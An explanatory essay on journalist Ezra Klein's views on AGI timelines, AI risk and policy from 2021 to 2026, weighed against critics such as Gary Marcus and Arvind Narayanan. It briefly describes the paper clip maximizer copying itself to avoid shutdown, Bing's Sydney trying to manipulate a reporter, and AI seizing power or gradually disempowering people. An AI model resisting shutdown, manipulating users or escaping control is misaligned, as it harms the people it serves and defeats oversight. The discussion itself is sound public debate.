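# Ezra Klein on the arrival of AGI, the risks of AI and the unreadiness of government

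## Who Ezra Klein is and what he argued about AI from 2021 to 2024

Ezra Klein is an American journalist, an opinion columnist at The New York Times and the host of its podcast The Ezra Klein Show. He started as a blogger in the mid-2000s, then worked at The American Prospect and The Washington Post, where he founded and ran the policy blog Wonkblog. He left the Post in 2014 to co-found Vox, an explanatory news site, and joined the Times in 2021. He wrote *Why We're Polarized* (2020) and, with Derek Thompson, *Abundance* (2025), which Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025) summarizes as a case for more housing, infrastructure, clean energy and innovation. He is a policy reporter who spent fourteen years in Washington, and leading Democrats read him. In March 2021 he appeared on 80,000 Hours, a podcast about the world's most pressing problems, and the host said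 that 40% of the incoming Biden administration followed him on Twitter.

### The terms

Klein uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean AI that can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, and do it better. Others define it differently. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models.

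*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Klein has illustrated a failure of alignment with a stock example, the paper clip maximizer. Someone tells a powerful system to make paper clips, and it sets about turning the whole world into them. It also copies itself onto every computer it can find, because it couldn't make paper clips if it were shut off. Such scenarios contribute to worry about *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

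How quickly AI might go from AGI to superintelligence is a separate dispute. If AI can do AI research, each system can help build a better successor, which then does the same (*recursive self-improvement*). In a *fast takeoff*, or "foom", this loop carries AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or months. In a slower takeoff, this takes years or decades, and institutions have some time to react. Researchers have tended to expect the slower version. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked people who publish at the main machine learning conferences to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that machines would then become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

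### A neglected subject

In the 2021 interview, Klein used AI as one example of how journalism misjudges what matters. He argued that subjects that were important in the past, such as tax policy, have congressional committees, think tanks and lobbyists that keep them in the news whether or not they still deserve it. He thought AI would matter more than marginal tax changes over the next 10 or 15 years but had "very little infrastructure for considering it". He said that no committee in Congress mainly dealt with AI, nobody in the executive branch had it as their distinctive job, and no place like Brookings had a big programme on it.

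When Klein returned to the podcast in 2023, 80,000 Hours described the earlier conversation as a warning that Washington would come to regret neglecting AI. That paraphrase is a bit stronger than what he said. The closest he came was worrying that "we're missing the thread of our own era". In the same answer, he said he didn't know whether he should be writing about AI, gene editing, cell-based meat or antibiotic resistance.

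He also thought existential risk from AI got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next twenty years, and that it got this coverage because it reads like the news stories before a Terminator film. He wanted more attention to jobs and inequality. But in The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021) of his interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he described himself as "very influenced" by effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. At Vox he had helped to launch Future Perfect, a section built on the movement's priorities. Still, he distrusted its habit of attaching probabilities to things nobody can measure. He told 80,000 Hours that a figure like 1 in 30 looks far more convincing to readers than talk of a low but real chance, even though it may rest on no more data, but two years later he relied on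 such a figure himself.

### Whose machines?

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, the Times reporter Kevin Roose talked for two hours with the chatbot Microsoft had put into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote about stealing nuclear codes and tried to persuade Roose that his marriage had gone stale and that it was his true love. Klein (2023), in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, found this less eerie than other people did. He argued that Sydney was a text predictor and had given Roose what he seemed to want, since Roose had asked about its "shadow self" and human beings have written countless stories about sinister machines.

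That embarrassed Microsoft, and it led Klein to ask, "Who will these machines serve?" People who work on alignment ask how to get a system to do what we want, and Klein wanted to know who "we" are. He drew on the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had told him in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", meaning fears about how capitalism will use technology against us. Klein added that there is plenty to worry about when the state controls technology too, and that the ways governments could use AI, and in many cases already have, "make the blood run cold".

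Nearly all the rest of the column, which Portside republished as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, was about companies. Chatbots arrived first in search, he argued, because that is where the advertising money is, even though the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell told him they were terribly suited to the job. Advertising is persuasion, and a chatbot that had huge amounts of his personal data and worked for the highest bidder frightened him more than Sydney did. He would rather pay a monthly fee for an assistant, but he doubted that the market would settle the matter well, since companies living off advertising might collect so much more training data that they would win anyway. He warned that if Washington waited too long, the winners would have the money and the users to resist any rules. He ended by amending Chiang once more, writing that most fears about capitalism are really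 fears about our inability to regulate it.

The column's argument doesn't involve AGI and resembles those of critics who worry about what companies do with AI now, but Klein didn't see himself as one of them. Speaking to 80,000 Hours that July, he described a "weird forgotten middle" between the people worried about bias and misinformation and the people worried about extinction. He thought they had neglected how everybody was going to make money.

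### *This Changes Everything*

Two weeks after the Sydney column, Klein was writing about human extinction as a real possibility. *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023), published on 12 March, starts from a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI is more profound than electricity or fire, and asks readers to suppose for a few minutes that he is right. Klein writes that people expect tomorrow to be like today and are almost always correct, but he no longer thought they could extend that expectation ten or twenty years ahead.

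His reason was the rate at which chatbots were improving, which mattered more to him than what existing ones could do. He compared the moment to the first weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded crazy. He took his timescale from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had written that the step from AI having a "large impact on the world" to an "unrecognizably transformed world" would more likely take years than decades, and might take months. This estimate is about takeoff, the period after AI already has a large impact, and it leaves open when that period will begin. Klein doesn't draw the distinction, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that Christiano expected the world to be transformed within a few years of 2022. Klein did allow that developers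 might hit a wall, but he asked, "But what if they don't?"

Klein then cited a survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that people would fail to control future advanced AI, and that this failure would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%. Klein asked his readers whether they would work on a technology they thought had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

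He reported the question and the figure correctly, but the figure was the higher of two. AI Impacts put this question to only a subset of its 738 respondents, who were 17% of the researchers it had contacted. Another subset got a broader question, about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment by any route, and their median was 5%. The two medians are inconsistent, because the broader outcome includes the narrower one and can't be less likely. AI Impacts suggested that the cause was noise, or people's tendency to find a more detailed story more probable. Respondents also disagreed widely about the long-run effect of advanced AI. 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and 25% gave zero. The results were roughly similar when the survey ran again in 2023, with 2,778 researchers by Gizmodo's count. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of 5% or 10% for all three of its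 extinction questions.

The survey's dates fit the column less well. As a group, the 2022 respondents put even odds on machines outperforming human workers at every task by 2059. Klein relied on the survey for his claim about AI's danger and on Christiano for his claim about its speed, but he didn't tell readers that the survey's respondents, the source of the 10% figure, mostly expected a long wait.

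Klein had better evidence about the people building AI, because he had moved to the Bay Area in 2018 and regularly spent time with them. He described a community with "an altered sense of time and consequence". He kept asking them why they worked on AI if they thought calamity so possible. When pressed, many answered from something like the AI's perspective, saying they felt a responsibility to usher a new form of intelligence into the world. Klein borrowed his colleague Ross Douthat's image of a summoning by people with no idea what will come through the portal. He had often been tempted to think that these people were nuts, as the crypto enthusiasts had been. He rejected the comparison because crypto had only ever offered an unlikely future, while AI had already produced results, including the predicted structures of tens of thousands of proteins.

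By July he had a less mystical explanation. He told 80,000 Hours he was puzzled that so many people who were terrified of AI worked inside the labs, caught in a competition they admitted they couldn't stop. He guessed that working on AI is "really cool and fun", whereas working on AI regulation in Washington is "kind of a pain in the ass". This explanation seems more likely than the earlier one, if only because it assumes less about anyone's inner life.

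Klein also pointed to competition in the March column. If one company slows down, another speeds up, and the same goes for the United States and China, so suggesting a pause "has come to seem childish". He quoted Katja Grace, who ran the survey, mocking people who are arrogant enough to think they can build a god-machine but regard coordinating with one another as delusional. Klein concluded that humanity must either speed up its adaptation to these systems or make a "collective, enforceable decision" to slow their development, and that even doing both might not be enough.

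This programme is thin, since he didn't say who would enforce a slowdown or what faster adaptation would involve, and his proposals for regulation only began to appear that April. The choice also depends on how fast AI improves. If the survey's date of 2059 were right, ordinary adaptation might be enough, and Klein was far from sure that it was wrong. In July he still had "a fair amount of scepticism" that AGI would arrive anytime soon. He thought a modest takeoff more likely than a vertical one, but added that he didn't trust any view he held about takeoff rates. The column argues from a possibility he thought too serious to ignore, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

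### The Amodei interview

A year later Klein interviewed Dario Amodei, who did have a forecast. Amodei had led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive. In The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), released on 12 April, Klein introduced him as a chief advocate of the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Klein warned that these "laws" are only observations from a few years of data. But Amodei believed the trend would continue, and thought systems like those in science fiction were two to five years away.

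According to the transcript, he forecast that AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with tools and little supervision, would arrive within three to 18 months, with increasing ability. Getting them to work well would take one to four more generations of models, or roughly three to 24 months. The obstacle was that errors compound over many steps. A job like a junior programmer's can run to 20 or 30 steps, and if each step goes right 99% of the time, all 30 go right only about 74% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 97%. Training a leading model then cost about $100 million. Models already in training would cost closer to $1 billion, and those of 2025 and 2026 perhaps $5 to $10 billion.

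Amodei also estimated when AI models might become more dangerous. Anthropic sorts its models by AI safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for handling viruses. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of someone misusing it to make biological weapons or carry out destructive cyber operations, and he thought that level could easily come that year or the next. Klein responded, "Oh, Jesus Christ." Amodei thought level 4 could come anywhere from 2025 to 2028. A model at that level could greatly strengthen a hostile state or come close to copying itself and surviving on its own. He avoided the term AGI, which he said had been useful ten years earlier. He compared it to the name of a city, which is useful when Chicago is on the horizon, but once you get there you start asking about streets.

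Klein questioned the curve itself less than what would happen when AI was applied in the real world. He pointed out that code gives quick feedback because a program either runs or it doesn't, whereas planning his son's birthday party depends on many things about children and places that he couldn't write down. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster. Klein raised a similar objection about drug discovery, where much of the delay comes from testing on animals and people. Amodei replied more vaguely that AI might find cleverer ways to run trials and recruit for them.

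Klein was blunter about safety. He said that *interpretability* research, which studies what goes on inside the models, had perhaps found a path to understanding something with the "cognitive complexity of an inchworm", while the labs were trying to build a superintelligence. Amodei shared the concern, though he claimed substantial progress on models from about six months before. But Anthropic had to keep up with the market, and if it stopped, others would not. Klein observed that there was always a reason to keep going.

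In their sharpest exchange, about power, Amodei said it felt wrong for a technology this strong to ultimately stay in private hands. Klein had heard similar things from the heads of most of the AI companies, and it reminded him of the prayer to be made chaste, but not yet. Amazon had just put $2.75 billion into Anthropic and would not want to see that investment nationalised. OpenAI's board was meant to be able to press the off switch, but it failed when it tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Klein knew of no case in which a private industry had built something so powerful and then handed it over to the public.

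Amodei agreed that Klein was right to be sceptical. He suggested that companies might hand over the most dangerous capabilities and keep the rest of the business, and said that governments had made industry do what they wanted in the world wars. Klein replied that it had taken actual world wars to do that. Amodei hoped that a convincing demonstration of danger would be enough, so that "we learn bloodlessly", but he offered no mechanism for this.

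Near the end Klein brought up his children, then two and five. When he was reporting on AI, he lay in bed wondering what world he should prepare them for, because he believed there was "some chance" that everything Amodei said was true. Eleven months later he opened an episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, by saying himself that AGI was near.

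## Klein's claim that AGI is near, and the case against it

### The forecast of March 2025

Klein began *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, released on 4 March 2025, by saying that for a couple of months, person after person from the AI labs and from government had come to tell him that AGI was about to arrive. They used to think it would take 5 to 15 years, but now they expected it in two or three, during Donald Trump's second term. They pointed to the products the labs were releasing and to what they saw at work.

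Up to that point Klein was reporting other people's views, but he then said that he thought they were right, and that listeners who had been telling themselves AGI wasn't coming needed to question that. He also thought there was "a good chance" that AI would turn out to be "the thing that matters" about this era. He admitted that he didn't know what AGI would do to jobs or to war, but he hardly hedged his claim about when it would arrive. His conversation with Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's former adviser on AI, was mostly about policy.

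The testimony is weaker than it sounds. The officials presumably learned much of what they knew from the labs, so the two groups weren't independent witnesses. Not everyone in the labs had changed their minds either, since "two or three years" from March 2025 falls inside the range that Amodei gave Klein in April 2024. Klein's view had changed more, as he was still sceptical in July 2023.

Klein had given some reasons of his own two months earlier, in his January 2025 column *Now Is the Time of Monsters*. A German newsletter post by asator, *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment*, includes a long extract. Klein wrote that he had covered AI for years without making it part of his daily routine, because it was like an intern who needed more supervision than the help was worth. Over the previous six months, he said, the models had improved enough to be worth using, and he now used ChatGPT much as he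 used a search engine.

Klein also cited scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to compare the fluid intelligence of people and machines. The best AI score was 5% in the middle of 2024, and by the end of the year the most powerful version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88%. He added that o3 was better at writing code than all but the most celebrated human coders. That was true of programming tests but not of programming as a job, since programmers still had plenty of work to do in 2025. Still, such a fast rise in ARC-AGI scores is a reason to expect AGI sooner, and a better reason than the predictions of people who work at OpenAI.

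### Gary Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He agreed that AGI would matter enormously when it came, but he put the chance of its arriving within two to three years at "almost zero". He was taking AGI to mean a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can.

He first questioned Klein's sources. He argued that AI companies need people to believe AGI is imminent, because nothing else would justify their valuations, and that they have convinced many officials who aren't technical experts. Apart from mentioning a good experience with Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, Klein had mostly passed on what people in industry and government told him.

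Marcus then listed four abilities that AGI would need and that current models lacked: generalising abstractions to cases unlike the training data, reasoning over abstractions reliably, keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and understanding complex sentences. He had published the same list in 2001, in *The Algebraic Mind*, and thought nobody had since found a principled solution to any of the four. His main example was multiplication, where OpenAI's o1-mini failed at problems that any good scientific calculator can do, such as multiplying a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one. He saw three possibilities: all four problems would be solved almost at once, AGI was impossible, or reaching it would be a slog, with some problems solved within a few years and others taking longer. He thought the last by far the most plausible.

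Multiplication is an odd test of AGI in Klein's sense, because a person working at a computer would open a calculator. Marcus anticipated this objection. He cared about arithmetic because it shows clearly whether a model has learned a rule or only a lot of examples. In most other fields outsiders can't tell, because the companies don't share their training data.

He also complained about what the episode left out. OpenAI's Orion project, which was supposed to become GPT-5, ran late, disappointed people and came out as GPT-4.5, to mixed reviews and at a very high price. Grok 3 was 15 times the size of Grok 2 but hadn't impressed people much either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had acknowledged that AI's effect on GDP was minimal so far. Even favourable reviewers of Deep Research saw no sign of originality in it, and the industry had been promising driverless cars for over a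 decade. Marcus allowed that AI might soon replace average people at some tasks, but he flatly denied that it would replace the best ones within a few years.

His last objection was that export controls on chips and huge investments in infrastructure rest on the assumption that AGI is close and that language models will lead to it. If language models are the wrong route, the United States is spending heavily on the wrong technology while cutting the research that might find a better one. He also asked what the United States would gain from a six-month lead over China, given how quickly rivals had been copying each other.

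Marcus praised Buchanan for urging "intellectual humility" on Klein. Klein emailed Marcus to say that Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about what to do, not about when AGI would come. Marcus granted that Klein "may well be right", so Buchanan can't be counted among those who doubt the short timeline.

### What AI could do by 2026

A year later, in The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), first released on 24 February, Klein said that people covering AI had always been talking about the future, and that this period was over. He said Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could now program faster and better than most coders. An index of software companies' shares had fallen by 20%, and engineers he had known for years, some of them sceptics, were writing to say they didn't see how their jobs could exist in a year or two.

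Klein's guest was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark had once written a small simulation of predators and prey as a hobby. Over Christmas he asked Claude Code for the same thing, and in about ten minutes it built a better one, which he estimated would have taken a skilled programmer several hours or even days. At first he had described what he wanted in one sloppy paragraph and got something full of bugs. It worked once he had Claude interview him and turn his answers into a detailed specification. Some of his colleagues ran five agents at a time, with a sixth to monitor them.

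Klein recalled that Amodei had wanted Claude to write 90% of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and asked whether it had happened. Clark said "comfortably the majority", without giving a figure. He added that Claude had written almost all of Claude Code, and that the company-wide share could reach 99% by the end of 2026 if things sped up a lot. Yet Anthropic employed more people with software engineering skills than it had two years before. Clark explained that automation goes only as fast as its slowest step, and people move to that step. When Claude began producing much more code, checking and merging it became the bottleneck, so the engineers worked on that. AI can therefore write most of the code and still leave a lot of work for people. Clark was also describing his own company's product, and he offered anecdotes where measurements would have been more useful.

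By the autumn there was evidence that didn't rely on anecdotes. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. In mathematics at least, Marcus's confident claim about the best humans proved wrong in less than two years.

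Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) scored a year and a half of forecasts about AI more broadly. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, did worst along with the general public. Both groups expected too little progress, as did AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were closer. Todd had been more bullish than most, yet he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. So believing people in the labs, which looked credulous in March 2025, served Klein better than following Marcus's advice to discount them would have.

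That doesn't refute Marcus, because a computer can check a proof, so a model that makes many mistakes can keep trying until it gets one right. Klein had made much the same point about code to Amodei in 2024. And Clark, who has good reason to promote Claude, said in February that it was still liable to "get wildly confused" in ways he found unintuitive. Marcus's case has held up best on reliability in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

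### Capability and power

Klein himself questioned whether agents make their users much more effective. He raised this when Clark described a colleague who gives five Claudes research tasks, goes for a run and comes back to read the results. Klein distrusts what he calls the Matrix theory of the mind, the idea that you could download knowledge through a port in the back of your head. In his experience as a reporter, ideas come from doing the reading and writing bad first drafts. His producers could read everything for him and write a report, but when he relies on the report, the interview doesn't work. He worried that people with agents would feel productive while spending their days absorbing "B level reports". Clark replied that most people manage two to four hours of creative work a day, and that AI can take over the drudgery around it, such as attaching the right document to every calendar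 invitation. That would save time, but it falls far short of transforming the economy. The Ezra Klein Show's *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), as the episode was first titled, came with a note that it wasn't yet clear whether agents made their users meaningfully more productive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed version of this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be just as large but to take decades. Unlike Marcus, who thought the models would stall, they are willing to assume that the models will keep getting better, but deny that this will quickly change much else.

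They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages, each of which limits how fast the process can go. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products from it, such as a code editor. People have to learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws have to change around them. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, which are based on the essay, stress the gap between the first two stages, because testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Benchmarks make this problem worse because, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the argument, the tasks that are easiest to measure tend to be the least like real professional work.

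The next step in the argument is that intelligence isn't power, which gives Klein's interview with Narayanan its title (The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, 9 October 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor explained this step in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do in the world lie outside the system, in regulation, liability and the way firms work. A more intelligent model doesn't remove them, even if it can redesign itself to become more intelligent. American air traffic control, for example, runs on mid-twentieth-century technology at enormous cost, and a shortage of intelligence isn't what prevents its modernisation. Earlier technology has also already sped up the parts of a job that were easy to speed up, so AI often improves a step that wasn't slowing the work down. In law and science, competition can cancel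 out the gains, because everyone produces more and nobody is better off.

They also think people confuse access with use. Hundreds of millions of people can get a new model the day it is released, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year. Radiology is the usual example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

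Awkwardly, news about capability can't count against the theory. Its authors say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They do make some predictions that could fail, such as that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. By July 2026 that admission had moved from a footnote to the main argument. In a keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, though he still thought that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

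In February, Clark had said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research only "in a very peripheral way", and that the company was still building the tools to tell whether the loop was closing. If the loop does close, the exception may matter more than the rule.

Klein takes this view seriously. He discussed the essay at length in a 2025 column, and he had accepted part of it before Narayanan came on the show, when he questioned whether agents were making anyone more productive. But he had also raised a difficulty for it in the Clark interview, where he said that AI systems change within months, people take longer to learn new skills, and governments are slower still. Narayanan thinks slow institutions give society time to adapt. Klein worried that more time might only let the disruption get worse, because the systems would keep improving while displaced workers retrained. Both could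 be right about different people. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise around AI protects its own staff, but not a copywriter whose clients switched to AI in an afternoon.

### How much of the forecast has come due

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Klein's forecast of AGI doesn't require any of them, but his belief that AI will be what people remember about this era requires something like the third, at least if he means the next few years. He and Narayanan therefore disagree mainly about whether capability quickly leads to social change.

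So far, AI is spreading steadily through most of the economy, not suddenly. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share was flat. Narayanan would say that even these figures overstate AI's spread, since "use" can mean almost anything.

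However, customers are buying AI much faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they were at $100 billion by July. Most companies can't yet see an effect on their profits, though. On balance, Narayanan has the stronger argument about speed, but two years is a short time to test a theory about decades.

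Klein's window of two to three years from March 2025 runs from March 2027 to March 2028, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. It's already fair to say that Klein was right about the direction and pace of AI capability, and right to tell people that the progress was real. It's too early to say whether he was right about AGI. By his own account it hadn't arrived in February 2026, when he told Clark that AI was better than the median college graduate at a lot of things but rarely better than the best person in a field.

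Professional forecasters mostly expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This test is stricter than Klein's "almost anything", and the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Its members also belong to groups whose forecasts Todd found too slow, so those dates are probably late. It is hard to say how late, because a wrong forecast about a benchmark doesn't tell you much about every occupation in the economy.

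Forecasters who follow AI more closely expect AGI sooner, but they still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, sees an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. So even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, sees about a one in five chance of something well beyond AGI within a year of the end of Klein's window.

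The predicted period may also end without settling whether Klein was right. His definition uses the phrase "better than a person" but doesn't specify which person, and Marcus can always demand more reliability than any model has shown. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards.

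## Which dangers Klein takes most seriously, and who disagrees

### A slow handover

Klein gave his fullest account of AI's dangers on 19 December 2025 to the AI podcast The Last Invention. StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025) transcribes the episode. When the host asked whether we should take the risk of human extinction seriously, Klein said that he did, but that he didn't think it was "the right place to be thinking about right now".

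His main reason was that he doesn't believe in fast takeoff. He described it as an AI waking up one night, improving itself and becoming a "machine god" by morning, or spending six months quietly planning to become one. He thought there was "way too much friction in the world" for that, and that the story stacked too many assumptions. A scenario that needs five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has about a one in three chance overall. That would still be an alarming chance of extinction, so the objection only works if some of the assumptions are quite unlikely, and Klein didn't say which.

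He was clearer about friction when discussing AI's benefits. Americans already know they need more transmission lines, he said, but still don't build them, so he doubted that a cleverer machine would fix much. Narayanan makes a similar argument. But this kind of friction is an incomplete defence against a hostile AI, because permits and public hearings slow down people who obey the law, and an AI trying to seize power presumably wouldn't obey it.

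Klein fears a slow handover of decisions to AI systems, in which each step is "rational and inconsequential almost". A bank, for example, might let an AI approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, then larger ones, until after some years nobody at the bank can do the work or explain the decisions. Klein thought that in 20, 30 or 40 years, or less, huge parts of society could be out of human control in this way. He compared the result to the film *Wall-E*, in which people ride around in robotic chairs while machines run everything.

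He called such outcomes existential risks, though he thought most of them wouldn't lead to extinction. AI safety researchers worry about this route too. David Krueger of the University of Montréal calls something similar "gradual disempowerment", and in September 2025 he discussed it with Robert Wright of the NonZero Newsletter as an alternative to sudden takeover.

Klein also noticed that the more people use AI for everyday tasks, the less they believe that it will kill them. This makes it harder to warn about extinction, even though the people giving the warnings predict that AI will work its way into everything. Soon after ChatGPT came out, people were trading estimates of the probability of doom, and prominent technologists signed a letter asking for a six-month pause. Since then the public has got used to chatbots. The day before the interview, Klein had sent ChatGPT a photo of his desk,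 "an endless disaster zone", and found its advice on tidying it very helpful.

### Misaligned companies and countries

Klein said on the podcast that "the alignment problem is first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations". In his view, companies and countries are trying to beat their rivals first and worry about the human race second. He still thinks the heads of the labs care quite deeply. But once they have persuaded themselves that the safest course is to build AGI before someone careless does, they can justify racing as a safety measure. Klein added that their investors need them to believe this.

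He sees the same thing in government. Policymakers tell him they want AI to be fast, safe and "ours", meaning American and not Chinese. In his account, they always put "ours" first, partly because they have decided that only an American AI would be safe, and so they reject anything that conflicts with speed.

This extends his 2023 argument about capitalism to rivalry between states. A technical researcher could fairly reply that Klein has changed the subject, because even a well-intentioned lab with no competitors might fail to control what it built. But competition leaves less time to solve that problem, and people at the competing labs admit it. Clark (2026), who co-founded one of those labs and so was writing against his own interest, said in *Import AI 458* that without a coordinated global slowdown, commercial and geopolitical rivalries were drowning out the existential side of the technology.

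AI companies do sometimes hold back. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, that Altman had backed the plan, and that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of a model that failed the company's own safety tests. Klein said only that safety comes second, and this evidence counts against the stronger claim that commercial pressure always wins.

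### Companions

Klein's most confident demand is that companies not experiment on children by giving them artificial companions. Nobody knows, he said, what happens to people who grow up with such companions before other human beings have "well-formed" them. He mentioned a Grok companion, drawn as an anime woman, that by his account took off more clothes the more people used it. He also mentioned a Meta chatbot, speaking as the wrestler John Cena, that users could easily talk into sexual scenarios involving minors.

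He is less sure about adults. He expects AI to take over intimate relationships before it takes over the economy, because it is currently better at being a companion than at doing most people's jobs. He thinks this will be good for some people and very bad for others. He worries most about how an endlessly patient machine will affect what we expect of people, who have limited patience. He offered no evidence that this was happening yet, and it would be hard to measure.

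Klein's distrust of letting AI do the reading and the first drafts is more closely tied to the slow handover. He expects people to become less capable as AI systems improve. Someone who can no longer do a task can't tell whether the machine is doing it well, so weaker thinking would make the handover harder to reverse.

### Jobs

In the same interview Klein borrowed a distinction from the economics of immigration, between workers who complement existing ones by doing jobs that would otherwise go undone and workers who substitute for them by competing for the same jobs. He called AI "a technology of substitution", because developers train it to imitate how people work, and it doesn't sleep or join a union. Companies would still want some staff, but fewer. He also expected work to become less human before any mass unemployment, with AI interviewing applicants and watching employees.

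By May 2026 he had moved a long way from this. Klein (2026), in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, noted that American unemployment was 4.3% in March and that demand for software engineers was booming. He had been reading Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argues that something is always scarce, and that as people get richer they spend more on things in which the human element matters, such as tutors who know their children. Klein's own example was that there are more baristas than ever, even though Nespresso machines are everywhere.

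He also cited Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor at Arizona State University, on the effect of VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet. It appeared in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. The number of accountants then quadrupled over forty years, because cheaper financial analysis made people want much more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

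The column changes Klein's argument. In December he treated replacing workers as the purpose of the technology, but by May he treated it as something that might "perhaps" happen. He still expected some people to lose their jobs, and he thought society was less prepared for that than for a catastrophe. Congress supported nearly everyone during Covid because the shock was so total. Competition with China eliminated around two million jobs and devastated particular towns, but the country did very little for them. By the same logic, he wrote, displacing 8 million workers might be harder to handle than displacing 80 million.

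The evidence since then is mixed. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites payroll data in which Stanford economists found a 16% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and attribute the fall to rising interest rates. The lab leaders have also softened their predictions. Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* reports that Altman is "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs rather than whole ones.

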